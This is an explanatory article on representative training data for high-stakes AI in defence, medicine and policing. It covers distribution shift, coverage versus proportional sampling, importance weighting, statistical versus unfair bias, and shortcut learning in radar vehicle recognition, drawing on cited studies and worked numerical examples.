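# Representative training data for high-stakes AI: coverage, records of past operations, and making bias visible

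## What training data represent, and two meanings of bias

In machine learning, the method behind most current artificial intelligence (AI), a program adjusts itself until its answers fit a set of examples, called training data, rather than following rules that programmers wrote for the task. Training data come from some earlier activity, such as a hospital's care of its patients, a police force's patrols or a military campaign. They reflect where that activity took place, which instruments people used, and whom they chose to examine, stop or watch. The finished system is often used in a different setting, and in medicine, policing and defence, a mismatch between the two settings can harm people's health or lead to the loss of their liberty or lives.

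In 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a mismatch of this kind. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental target-recognition program performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. It was then given data from another sensor, which looked for multiple missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was now right about 25% of the time, although it put its own accuracy at 90%. He attributed the failure to the data rather than the algorithm, saying "we fed it the wrong training data."

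This is an official's spoken account, not a published test. It doesn't include the number of images or define accuracy, so outsiders cannot check the figures. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell from the account which change lowered the accuracy. The story has also become less precise in retelling. A 2026 article in Air Force Times attributes the 25% to "real conditions", though Simpson spoke only of data from a second sensor.

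Although the case is thinly documented, it raises three questions about any such system: what the data covered, where they came from, and how a user could have known there was a problem. In this case, the data apparently covered only one viewpoint. According to Defense One's article, armed forces may have a great deal of overhead imagery and very little of any other type because the other types were not useful on the battlefield, so the examples available today depend on past needs. A user could not have detected the problem from the program's own confidence.

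### Learning from examples, and testing on more of the same

In supervised learning, the method most relevant here, each training example pairs an input with the right answer, or label: an image with the word "missile", or a patient's record with a diagnosis. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as a function with adjustable parameters, which training brings as close as possible to the true link between inputs and answers. The paper, written for engineers who must certify aircraft, trains and cars, stresses that data determine what a learned component does, as instructions do for ordinary software. A gap in the training set is therefore rather like a missing page in the specification, but harder to notice.

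Developers check a model on a test set, which is made up of examples kept out of training. A model does well on these if it has learned a wider pattern rather than just memorised its training set, and developers then say that it generalises. But the test examples usually come from the same pool as the training examples, so a model may pass and still have learned a pattern that does not hold where people will use it. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, warn that calling such a model "generalisable" claims more than the test can show. If the Air Force's developers had held back a fifth of their oblique images as a test set, the recogniser would presumably have passed.

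The procedure rests on the assumption that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones, meaning that each combination of input and answer turns up about as often as before. Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician David Hand, who thought this assumption "perhaps more often incorrect than correct". Failures of this assumption are called distribution shift.

### Changed inputs, changed frequencies, changed relations

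The inputs to a system can change while the correct answers for them stay the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the example of a threat-perception tool trained on rural data and then used in a city. The correct label for a truck is the same there, but its surroundings look different from those in the training data.

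Sometimes the frequency of outcomes changes, which is called label shift. Suppose a program catches 90% of pneumonia cases on chest X-rays and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients. In an emergency department where one patient in ten has pneumonia, 1,000 patients produce 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones. In a screening clinic where one in a hundred has it, 1,000 patients produce 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Infected lungs look the same in both places, but an alarm is right half the time in the emergency department and only about one time in twelve in the clinic.

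The relation between input and outcome can also change, which is called concept shift. Chasalow and Levy retell a case from the historian Dan Bouk. In the 1880s, major American life insurers charged African American applicants the standard rate for two-thirds of the standard benefit, and justified this with mortality figures from the 1870 census and other sources. Activists replied that, because of the Civil War, the past no longer predicted the future. If they were right, the same facts about an applicant no longer implied the same risk of early death, even if the old figures had been accurate at the time. Only new data on deaths and survivals can show whether the relation has changed.

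Real situations mix these. The inputs to Simpson's recogniser changed, and the frequency of targets may have changed too, because the second sensor looked for several missiles at once.

### Matching proportions or covering every case

People who ask whether a training set suits a new situation usually ask whether it is "representative", but they use that word for two different properties. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) distinguish them in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*. A sample may reflect a population, with each group making up the same share of the sample as of the population, which is called proportional representativeness. A sample may also cover a population, with enough of every group regardless of its share.

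Proportions and coverage need different measures. For proportions, we can measure the distance between the sample's distribution and the population's, for instance as the least work needed to turn one into the other if both were heaps of earth. For coverage, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest measures of diversity such as Shannon entropy, −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ, where sᵢ is the share of the sample in category i. Entropy is highest when all categories are equally large, and computing it doesn't require knowing the population's proportions. A cruder measure is a minimum count for each category. *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025) gives the example of 900 patient records, of which 500 are mild cases, 150 moderate and 250 severe. If a model needs at least 200 of each, there are too few moderate cases, even if 150 in 900 is exactly their share among real patients.

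A training set that matches natural proportions can give poor coverage of a rare but dangerous case. Suppose a recogniser will scan aerial images, one in a thousand of which shows a missile launcher. A proportional training set of 10,000 images contains about ten launchers, far too few if launchers vary by type, angle, season and camouflage. Getting 500 in the natural proportion would require half a million images. Developers could instead seek out launchers and build a set of 10,000 images in which 5% show one. That set covers launchers better but overstates their frequency fiftyfold, so a model trained on it will tend to raise too many alarms unless its developers correct for the true rate. Survey statisticians make this kind of correction with weights. As de Waal and Scholtus (2023) recall, Horvitz and Thompson showed in 1952 that unequal sampling does not bias an estimate of a population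 total if each unit gets a weight inversely proportional to its chance of selection. Weights can restore the true proportions, but not make up for a type of launcher missing from the images.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measured the trade-off on US census data. They used linear regression to predict the incomes of 195,665 Californians, training on samples of 31,306 people. One kind of sample was a miniature of the state by age, sex and race. Another improved coverage by favouring people with unusual combinations of characteristics. On other Californians, the coverage sample's mean squared error was about 5% higher than the miniature's (0.832 against 0.792). On the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the coverage sample did better in 41 of the 50, with an average improvement of 4%. It also reduced the gap between predictions for White and Native American Californians from 0.24 to 0.16, on a scale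 where zero means no gap. This gap measures differences in predicted income, not in accuracy.

These effects are modest and come from a simple model on an easy problem, so their sizes should not be applied to missile recognition. Their direction is what one would expect, though, since proportional data suit the average case in a familiar place and coverage gives some protection in an unfamiliar one. That protection is limited because the sampling method finds a neglected group only if its members look unusual in the recorded characteristics. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite work on image collections in which sampling for visual variety did not reliably improve the balance of men and women.

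Under European aviation rules, training data should have both properties. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency wants "completeness", meaning that the data cover the combinations of conditions in which the system is to operate, and "representativeness", meaning that they follow the distribution specified for those conditions. The agency sets no numerical threshold for either. Stefani and colleagues propose an order of preference for the source of that distribution: real-world data, then reference simulations, then a physically reasonable assumption, then expert judgement. Their demonstration uses simulated near mid-air collisions, so the data have to match the distribution of dangerous encounters rather than that of ordinary flying, where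 such encounters are very rare. Choosing the target distribution sensibly can therefore reduce the conflict between proportion and coverage.

### Representative of what, and for what

Statisticians have argued about the word "representative" for more than a century. In 1895 the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a well-chosen part of a population could stand in for a full count. Some members found the idea dangerous. According to *Sample representation in the social sciences*, their main complaint was that Kiær lacked a justification for reasoning from the part to the whole. He hoped for a miniature that would match the population even on characteristics he had not checked. Chasalow and Levy call this ideal impossible because there is no end to the characteristics, and combinations of them, that a sample would have to match. In 1934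 Jerzy Neyman treated representativeness as a property of the sampling method rather than of the sample. A disproportionate sample could still support sound estimates if the statistician knew each unit's chance of selection. Training data that were by-products of a campaign or a hospital's routine seldom meet that condition, because nobody knows how likely a given vehicle or patient was to enter the records.

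People still use "representative" in different senses. William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller surveyed its uses in four papers published in 1979 and 1980, from which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard take six meanings: unsupported praise for the data, the absence of selective forces, a miniature of the population, a typical or ideal specimen, coverage, and a promise to specify the sampling method later. (*Statistics and language* counts nine.) Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also examined 108 machine learning papers that presented new datasets in one track of the 2021 NeurIPS conference. They found that 61% appealed to coverage, 14% to a miniature and 9% to unsupported praise, with some papers using several senses at once. *Metric Hub* (2026), on the quality of medical data, groups variety, dataset size, level of detail and class balance under "representativeness". *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity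 in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) uses the word to mean coverage of common features, which would leave out the rare launcher.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard conclude that a sample can be representative only for some purpose, not in general. This seems right, and it matters in practice. The oblique missile images, for example, may have represented what the first sensor saw perfectly well. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), on skin-cancer detection, goes further and argues that even a perfect sample of one population gives no evidence of how a model will perform in another. That is a little strong, since two populations may be alike, but the likeness needs its own evidence. If a supplier calls a dataset representative without naming the population and the task, nobody can check the claim.

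### Bias as skew and bias as unfairness

"Bias" also has two meanings. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish a neutral account from a value-laden one. On the neutral account, bias is any skew of a system towards some characteristic, environment or behaviour. A self-driving car trained in London will drive better in London, and that skew is welcome if the car will only ever drive there. On the value-laden account, bias is a system's tendency to treat certain groups of people unfairly, often by gender, age or ethnicity, and it is bad by definition.

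Engineers who want reliable performance need a morally neutral word for skew. Delseny and colleagues treat biases as inherent in learning, since every choice of dataset, model and measure of error introduces some. People who worry about discrimination in healthcare or law enforcement object that this neutral wording makes injustice sound like a technical fault. Some of them hold that unfairness is what separates bias from ordinary unreliability. States that have raised bias in talks on autonomous weapons mostly share that concern. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that policymakers define bias in military AI accordingly, as skewed performance that leads to unjustifiably different behaviour depending on characteristics such as race, gender and class.

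Statistical bias is a systematic skew of data or outputs towards some conditions, with no moral judgement implied. Unfair bias is a systematic skew that treats some groups of people unjustifiably worse. Simpson's recogniser had statistical bias, and nothing in his account suggests unfair bias. The dispute over life insurance shows why accuracy does not rule out unfairness. The insurers' opponents disputed the figures, but they also argued that people had a right to equal treatment, an argument that would hold even if the mortality tables were correct. Blanchard and Bruun make a related point about armed conflict. A dataset may correctly record where forces targeted terrorist cells and still reflect that they watched some places and groups far more closely than others.

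Blanchard and Bruun group the origins of bias under three headings. Bias in society covers historical inequalities that enter data and decisions about which systems to build, as when Western church architecture is taken to represent all protected buildings. Bias in data processing and algorithm development covers choices about labels, goals and proxies, such as treating age or gender as a sign that someone is a combatant. Bias in use arises after deployment, when people trust the output too much or use a system in a setting its designers did not foresee, as when they use the rural threat-perception tool in a city.

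The scheme suits unfair bias better than statistical bias. Blanchard and Bruun regard society as the ultimate source of bias and place unrepresentative datasets mainly under that heading, but a dataset can have too few near-vertical missile images without social prejudice being the cause. The headings also overlap, since the recogniser's failure appeared in use but began with the choice of data. Most of the military examples are possibilities raised in the literature and by interviewees, not documented incidents, and Blanchard and Bruun describe the humanitarian consequences as relatively underexplored.

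## Why gaps in coverage cause errors in new situations

A model's overall error is the average of its errors in the conditions where people use it, weighted by each condition's share of cases. With two conditions, overall error = share₁ × error₁ + share₂ × error₂. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) starts from this sum to study how the make-up of a training set affects a model.

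In an invented example, a developer trains a model to recognise vehicles on 1,000 aerial images, 950 of desert and 50 of snow. On new images, the model is wrong 2% of the time in desert and 30% of the time in snow. If the new images have the same mix as the training images, the overall error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30%, or 3.4%. If a customer uses the model half in desert and half in snow, the overall error is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30%, or 16%. This is almost five times as high, although the error rate in each terrain is unchanged.

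The developer's own test would probably not have revealed the problem. Of 200 held-out images in the old mix, 190 show desert and ten show snow. The model makes about four mistakes on the desert images and three on the snow images, and seven mistakes in 200 looks like a good result. A developer who counted mistakes separately for each terrain might become suspicious, but ten snow images are too few to distinguish an error rate of 30% from one of 10%.

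### Why models do badly on rare conditions

The example assumes the 30% figure, but there are two reasons to expect a high error in snow. Training reduces the average error over the whole training set, and a percentage point of error in snow affects that average only one-nineteenth as much as a point in desert. If the model is too simple to suit both terrains, for instance because it uses a single brightness threshold for all images, training will fit it to the desert.

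A more flexible model avoids that conflict but still has only 50 images to learn what is peculiar to snow. Rolf and colleagues work through a simple case in which two groups share the same straight-line relation between inputs and outcome but each has its own baseline. The expected squared error for a group with n_g examples is then about σ² × (1 + 1/n_g), plus a small term that depends on the total number of examples, where σ² is noise that no model can remove. Every example helps to estimate the shared relation, but only a group's own examples help with its baseline. With 950 examples, uncertainty about the baseline adds about 0.1% to the unavoidable error, and with 50 it adds 2%.

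Fifty examples are therefore plenty for learning one number. A recogniser has to learn much more about snow, such as how tracks, shadows and half-buried vehicles look, so it will need many more examples. With no snow images, 1/n_g is undefined, because the data contain no information about the baseline for snow.

### Reweighting, and what the images are then worth

If a developer knows the future mix of inputs, the standard correction is importance weighting, which the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed in a 2000 paper on covariate shift. The developer multiplies the loss on each training example by a weight, which is how common such an input will be in the new situation divided by how common it is in the training set. For an even mix of terrains, each desert image gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and each snow image gets 0.5/0.05, or 10. The 950 desert images then count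 as 500, and so do the 50 snow images. Horvitz and Thompson's survey weights follow the same logic.

Shimodaira showed that this weighting helps when the model is too simple to be accurate everywhere, because the weights determine which cases it fits best. If the model's form is correct, ordinary training does better with large samples because it makes fuller use of the data. With smaller samples, raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1 can work better than either full weighting or ordinary training. A power of one half would give weights of about 0.73 and 3.2 here, and snow would count for 19% of the total.

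Weighting makes the result depend heavily on a few examples. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example, the weights add up to 1,000, and the squared weights add up to about 263 for the desert images and 5,000 for the snow images. Dividing 1,000,000 by 5,263 gives about 190, so the 1,000 images are equivalent to about 190 images drawn from an even mix. One mislabelled snow image now does as much damage as 19 mislabelled desert images. With the compromise weights, the effective sample size is about 720, but the model still learns mostly from desert images.

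Collecting the right images in the first place is better. Rolf and colleagues prove that for almost any combination of weights and group shares, some other combination gives the same estimate on average with less random variation. The better combination takes more examples from groups in which the losses vary more, and gives each of those examples a smaller weight. In the invented example, mistakes vary more in snow, so a tester who can collect 1,000 images should take about 770 of them from snow to get the most precise estimate of the error on an even mix.

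If the training set contains no snow images, reweighting cannot help, because the weight for snow is 0.5 divided by zero, which is undefined. The developer must then collect snow images, simulate them, or assume that vehicles in snow look enough like vehicles in the desert.

### Large datasets gathered selectively

To set weights, the developer must also know which conditions matter and how common each will be. Records of a past operation rarely provide this information, and having a very large number of them may not make up for its absence.

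The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018) how little size helps. He derived this identity:

average in the records − average in the population = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The term ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being recorded (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the quantity of interest. It is zero if recording had nothing to do with that quantity. The middle term depends on f, the fraction of the population in the records, and shrinks to zero as the records approach a full count. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population, and the average is harder to estimate when σ is larger. The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any dataset. The records alone are not enough to calculate ρ, because the values for unrecorded cases are missing.

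Suppose the records contain 1% of all vehicles in a region, half of the region's vehicles are armoured, and the correlation between being armoured and being recorded is 0.005, which is close to zero. The middle term is about 9.95 and σ is 0.5, so the records overstate the share of armoured vehicles by about 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 vehicles typically has an error of that size. In general, selectively gathered data are about as accurate as a random sample of f/((1 − f) × ρ²) cases, which here comes to 404. This formula does not include population size, so at this correlation, 1% of a million vehicles and 1% of a hundred million are both about as accurate as 400 random cases.

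Meng estimated a negative correlation of this size between answering a large 2016 US election survey and intending to vote for Donald Trump. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would have been no more accurate than answers from about 400 people chosen at random.

A model's error rate is an average too, so the identity also applies to tests. Suppose the recogniser's future work consists of 100,000 scenes, half of them in snow, and a tester checks it on 1,000 of them that happen to have the old mix of 95 to 5. The tester measures an error rate of about 3.4%, but the true rate is 16%. By Meng's formula, this test is about as accurate as one on eight scenes chosen at random. If the tester had recorded the terrain of each scene and weighted the results to match the future mix, the test would have been as accurate as one on well over a hundred random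 scenes. So knowing how cases entered the records can matter more than having many of them.

### How much a group's share matters

These formulas show that a missing condition can do great harm, but not how large a share of the training set it needs. Rolf and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb. They assume that the error for a group falls in two ways, with the number of examples from that group and with the total number of examples:

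error for group g ≈ σ_g² × n_g^(−p) + τ_g² × n^(−q) + δ_g

Here n_g counts the group's own examples and n counts all examples. The constants σ_g and τ_g set how much each kind of data matters, the exponents p and q set how quickly the benefit of more data shrinks, and δ_g is an error that no amount of data removes. Under this rule, overall error is lowest when each group's share of the data is proportional to (population share × σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)). If a customer will meet snow only 5% of the time, snow and desert are equally hard, and p is 1, the training set should be about 19% snow. Near the natural proportions, one more snow image lowers overall error more than one more desert image does, because it reduces the error in snow by enough to outweigh snow's rarity.

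They tested these ideas on five datasets: photographs of animals and vehicles, images of skin lesions, book reviews, records of online students, and incomes from the 1994 US census. They split each dataset into two groups, such as patients under 55 and patients 55 or older. They kept the training set at a fixed size, between about 3,900 and 50,000 examples depending on the dataset, and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%, running ten trials for each mix.

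The overall error barely changed over a wide middle range of group shares. It rose sharply in the photographs when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set, and in the lesion images when older patients made up less than 20%. The errors for the separate groups changed much more than the overall error, so a developer could often reduce one group's error while barely raising the overall error. In the formula fitted to the photographs, the other group's images did practically nothing to reduce a group's error, and quadrupling a group's own images roughly halved its removable error. In the fits to the reviews, student records and incomes, the total amount of data mattered more than the group's own share.

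Importance weighting helped most when a group's share was very small, and the benefit shrank as the mix improved. It had little effect on the student and income data and made predictions of book ratings worse. Another method, which trains the model to reduce the error of whichever group has the highest error, did better on both image datasets, but neither method could fully replace a well-chosen mix.

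Finding that mix in advance is harder. Rolf and colleagues drew a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each of two genres, fitted the formula, and used it to choose the mix for a larger set. On average, this gave a lower error for the worse-off genre than either natural proportions or equal shares. But across ten different pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre in a new set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost zero to 82%. A pilot sample of that size can suggest a direction, but the exact proportions are unreliable.

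### Varied places compared with repeated examples

In the desert example, the developer knows that terrain is the condition that matters. Often nobody knows which differences between places will matter, so a practical alternative is to gather examples in many places. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) tested this on a large scale. People demonstrated tasks with a hand-held gripper, and a robot learned to copy them. One task was to pour water from a bottle into a mug and put the bottle on a coaster. Another was to place a computer mouse on its pad, facing forward.

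For each task the researchers recorded 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different bottle or mouse in each. They trained versions of the robot's control program on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these environments, and on various fractions of the demonstrations from each. They then tested every version in eight new environments with new objects. Testers scored each step of the task, and a random draw decided which version ran next.

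Performance improved steadily with the number of environments. The shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law, so each doubling of environments cut it by a roughly constant proportion. In a related experiment that varied only the surroundings, performance still improved when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same, so the gain didn't come merely from having more data. Adding demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping. Performance levelled off at about 400 demonstrations in total with 8 environments and about 1,600 with 32, which is about 50 per environment in both cases. When the researchers applied this approach to two new tasks, using data that four people collected in an afternoon, the robot succeeded in new environments 87.5% of the time at folding towels and 90% at unplugging a charger.

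By analogy, the developer of the recogniser should prefer a few images from each of many places to another thousand from the same desert. The robot results are not a guarantee, though. The researchers based the power law on six points per curve and did not check its prediction that a near-perfect score in the mouse task would take 1,191 environments. The paper's claim about "any" new environment is based on tests in eight per task. The robot's vision component had also already learned from a large general collection of images. When the researchers trained that component from scratch on the demonstrations, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03, so 32 varied places were enough only after much broader training.

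### A limit on the error in a new domain

Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, asked what anyone can guarantee about a model's error in a new place before collecting labelled examples there. Leaving aside terms that shrink as the samples grow, their answer for yes-or-no classification is:

error in the new domain ≤ error in the old domain + D + λ

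Developers can measure the old error from labelled data they already have. D measures how much the inputs differ between the two domains, but only in ways that matter to the kind of model in use. Any two rules that this kind of model could learn will disagree with each other at some frequency in each domain, and D is the largest difference between those two frequencies for any pair of rules. Computing D requires inputs from both domains but no labels. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error, old plus new, that any single rule of this kind could achieve, so it is small if one rule can work well in both domains. Estimating λ requires labels from the new domain, so a developer who has only unlabelled images from there has to assume that it is small.

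In the invented example, two rules might agree on every desert image and disagree on every snow image. They would then disagree on 5% of the old mix and 50% of the even mix, so D is 45 percentage points. This gives an upper bound of 48.4% plus λ for the error on an even mix, although the actual error is 16%. Such bounds are typically loose, so a large D allows for a large error but does not mean that there will be one.

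Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, applied a similar idea to a model's internal representations to explain why results like those of Rolf and colleagues vary so much. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its internal representation, and the last layer computes the answer from that list. Among cases with the same correct answer, the representations of two groups may overlap almost completely or lie far apart. Alloula and colleagues measure this separation by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event and runs from 0 to 1. Suppose two developers retrain only the last layer, on data that differ only in the groups' shares. If the separation is at most ε, the two models' accuracies on a group differ by at most 2ε plus the difference in their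 overall accuracies.

In one experiment, a model classified handwritten digits as odd or even. The researchers coloured some digits red and others green, and separately divided them into low and high digits. Colour is irrelevant to the task, and the model's representations of red and green digits overlapped. Its representations of low and high digits were about twice as far apart. The researchers then retrained the model's last layer on sets with different shares of each group. Changing the share of red digits had almost no effect on accuracy, but accuracy on low or high digits dropped sharply as that group's share fell.

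They repeated the exercise with chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. For each way of dividing the data, they tried eleven mixes, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100%. The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether its retraining data contained only older patients or none. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it had trained on none from that source. For predicting which groups would benefit from a larger share, separation worked much better than three common explanations, all of which failed: that the group had been scarce in the earlier training data, that the model had done badly on it, or that its outcomes were lopsided. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by type of procedure or X-ray view raised average accuracy by about three percentage points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect.

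Most of these effects are modest, partly because the models had already learned from data of the same kind before retraining. Alloula and colleagues also warn that people could misuse the finding as an excuse not to collect data on marginalised groups. A coarse division such as white and non-white patients can hide a smaller group for which the share does matter. Still, before paying for new data, a developer can check how similarly a model represents, for example, a truck in snow and a truck in desert. Fifty snow images may be enough if the representations are similar, but probably not if they are far apart.

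So a gap that a person sees in the data is not necessarily a gap for the model. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) gives an example using computer-rendered scenes of two spheres, where the task was to work out the direction from which the camera viewed them. Ding fitted simple linear decoders to the internal representations of eight pretrained vision models, using cameras on one set of paths, and tested the decoders on other paths. For comparison, Ding also fitted decoders to measurements of the spheres and their shadows. Close to the original cameras, the best of these geometric decoders was as accurate as those fitted to the models. Well outside the original cameras' range, its error rose to 63 degrees (random guessing gives 90), while the error for seven of the eight models stayed between 6 and 8 degrees.

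The decoders were not trained on such views, but Ding points out that the models' original training may well have included similar ones. The result therefore supports broad earlier training more than doing without coverage. Radar images are a harder case because their appearance changes greatly with viewing angle. In Ding's tests, decoders also failed outside the original range for shapes whose visible cues depended on the camera's height.

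### When the right answer changes

Everything so far assumes that the correct answer for a given input stays the same. Better coverage of the old situation cannot help if that answer changes, which is called concept shift. Suppose the recogniser must decide whether a truck is hostile. In the old theatre of operations, 90% of trucks of a certain make belonged to the enemy. In the new one only 20% do, because allied forces drive them as well. If nothing else in the images helps to tell hostile trucks from others, the best rule in the old theatre is to flag every truck of that make, which is wrong 10% of the time. In the new theatre the same rule is wrong 80% of the time. Ten thousand more images from the old theatre, covering every terrain and angle, would not change this rule. Even a training set drawn equally from both theatres would lead to it, because 55% of the trucks would be hostile.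 In Ben-David's bound, λ is 90 percentage points here, since no rule based on these images does well in both theatres.

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured how often this happens in tabular data (rows of recorded facts such as age, occupation and hours worked). They trained models on US census records and traffic data from one place or period and tested them on data from another. They then compared accuracy in the two settings on the kinds of case that were common in both. Any loss of accuracy on those cases comes from a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, and the rest of the loss comes from a different mix of inputs.

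They examined 169 pairs of settings in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. In 87.2% of them, a changed relation accounted for more than half of the loss, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%. The pairs are not independent, since many share the same original setting, and all the data concern economics or transport. But in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues later examined 7,650 pairs from three tabular datasets and also found changed relations to be the more common problem. They note that changed inputs dominate in image data.

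This is probably because tables leave out things that affect the outcome, such as local wages or living costs, while a picture usually contains what a person needs to label it. Coverage is therefore probably the main concern for a recogniser that only has to name the type of vehicle. But an image may not show whether a vehicle is hostile, and a system that must judge this from images has the same weakness as one that works from tables.

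A changed mix of inputs can also greatly reduce accuracy on tabular data. Liu and colleagues used Californian income data to build an example in which most people in the training set were under 25 and most in the test set were older. Accuracy fell by 11.2 percentage points, and their method attributed none of the loss to a change in how the inputs relate to income. Algorithms designed to withstand such shifts did not solve the problem for either kind of change. They performed no better than ordinary algorithms in a later version of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which covers 60,000 combinations of methods and settings.

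New information from the new place worked better. A model trained to predict which Californians earned more than $50,000 was 10.3 percentage points less accurate in Puerto Rico, mostly because the relation between people's characteristics and their income was different there. Liu and colleagues found that this difference was concentrated among educated people in fields such as management, finance and teaching. Adding 250 labelled cases from that group improved accuracy more than adding 250 Puerto Ricans chosen at random. They also suspected that language played a part, because these jobs depend on communication and most Puerto Ricans speak Spanish. When they added each person's English proficiency from the census, the loss shrank to 2.1 points. The same addition brought no significant improvement in South Dakota.

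## How models learn the circumstances in which data were gathered

A model can also fail because of something its training set contains. In *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023) imagine a program that learns from a hundred images of a tank on gravel and a hundred of a truck on a meadow. The images cover both vehicles well, showing them from many sides. But a rule based only on the ground classifies all 200 correctly, and a program that learns this rule will label any vehicle on gravel a tank. The ground is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with it.

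### Why training and testing both reward shortcuts

Training reinforces the use of any part of the image that reduces errors. With cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for this kind of task, the size of each correction depends on how far the model's predicted probability is from the correct value. If the model initially gives "tank" and "truck" 50% each, an image of the tank produces a correction of 0.5. Once the gravel alone has raised the probability of "tank" to 99%, the correction is only 0.01, so training then does little to teach the model what a tank looks like.

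*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped many failures of this kind under the name "shortcut learning". It demonstrated the problem with pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would sort these pictures correctly, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or location. A simple neural network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than random guessing when the stars and moons appeared elsewhere, so it had learned location.

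A person would have used shape, but the other two rules fit the training pictures equally well. The rule a network learns depends on which is easiest for a network of its design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have used location in this way. But many convolutional networks rely heavily on surface texture, and will label a picture of a cat as an elephant if the cat has the texture of elephant skin.

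All three rules pass a test on held-back pictures because those pictures have the same layout. A test can distinguish the rules only if it includes pictures in which the cue and the right answer don't go together. Collecting more data from the same source does not help, since another thousand images of tanks on gravel would fit the wrong rule just as well. Geirhos and colleagues add that even very large and varied datasets usually contain many shortcuts.

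Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on where people will use the system. Cows usually stand on grass, so a program that treats grass as evidence of a cow will work on most farms and fail on a beach. In records of a past operation, the link between cue and object is often more accidental, for instance because a crew parked one vehicle in one spot for a day of recording.

### Recognising military vehicles by the ground around them

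The best-documented military case comes from synthetic aperture radar (SAR). A radar on a moving aircraft sends out pulses, and a computer combines the echoes into an image. This works at night and in any weather. A vehicle appears as a group of bright points with a dark shadow behind it. Radar engineers call the echoes from the surrounding ground "clutter".

In the 1990s a US military research programme called MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) recorded SAR images of ten types of military vehicle, including T-62 and T-72 tanks. These images became the standard test for automatic target recognition from radar. Developers train a program on images taken at a depression angle (the angle of the radar beam below the horizontal) of 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. The best programs now score about 99%. But *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues,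 2025) reports that most of the public images come from a single location. Peng and colleagues add that all the images of one vehicle type often share the same background.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how much the ground around a vehicle reveals about which vehicle it is. The main network was ConvNeXt-Small, a modern image-recognition model already trained on ordinary photographs. Shaya trained it further on several versions of the MSTAR images, three times on each. In the background-only version, a black square covered the vehicle in the training and test images. In the target-only version, everything outside a square around the vehicle was black.

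With full images, the network identified 99.1% of the vehicles. With the vehicle blanked out, it still identified 73.3% from only a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground around the edge of the image. Random guessing would give 10%. A smaller black square, which left more ground visible, gave almost the same result (74.9%), so the information is spread through the ground and not concentrated beside the vehicle. The vehicle alone was also enough for a high score (98.5%).

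These two controls show how much information each part of the image contains, but not which part a network uses when it can see both. To find that out, researchers have to test the trained network on altered images. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which blanking out the ground reduced a trained network's accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as much as blanking out the vehicle, which reduced it to 27%. Some of that loss may be due to the black areas, which the network had never seen before.

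Peng and colleagues came closer to a fair test by replacing the ground in the test images with real ground from elsewhere, recorded by the same sensor. Six networks that had scored between 96% and 98% lost between 48 and 73 percentage points. The vehicles and their shadows were unchanged, so the networks must have relied heavily on the ground.

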